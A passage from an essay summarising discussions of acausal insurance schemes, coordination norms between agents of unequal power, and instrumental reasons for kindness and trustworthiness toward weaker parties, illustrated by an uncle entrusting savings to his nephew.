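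In a discussion of a similar insurance scheme, Soares suspected that capable civilisations would find a better use for their resources than insuring everyone. They could search for agents who can see them and whose decisions depend on the civilisations' decisions. Another participant pointed out that humans can't yet do this, so only a more capable successor could join on our behalf. The reviewer who imagined the norm against spirals raised the possibility that humans aren't advanced enough to count as participants, or that our treatment of animals may already have marked us as defectors whom others are free to exploit.

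Another comment on *Schelling Goodness* argues that coordination norms clearly make sense between agents whose power differs by no more than a few orders of magnitude, but that it is hard to see why they should protect grass. Critch thinks the moral value of grass is close to zero but not exactly zero. Even if that is a good moral view, nobody has an instrumental reason to protect grass, because it can't predict anyone or withhold anything. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* applies more widely because its reason for kindness is that somebody stronger might be testing the agent. The post asks readers to be kind to unfortunate people, weaker countries and weaker animals, whether or not they can repay the kindness.

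The argument for trustworthiness concerns only those who have given their trust, so it doesn't need to cover grass. Someone who can refuse to trust an agent has at least a little power over it. The hard cases are people who have no alternative. An old man who can no longer manage his savings may have to hand them to his only nephew, whatever he thinks of the nephew's character. That character makes no difference to his decision, so step 1 fails. The nephew has an instrumental reason to be honest only if somebody else controls something he wants and would treat him worse for cheating his uncle.
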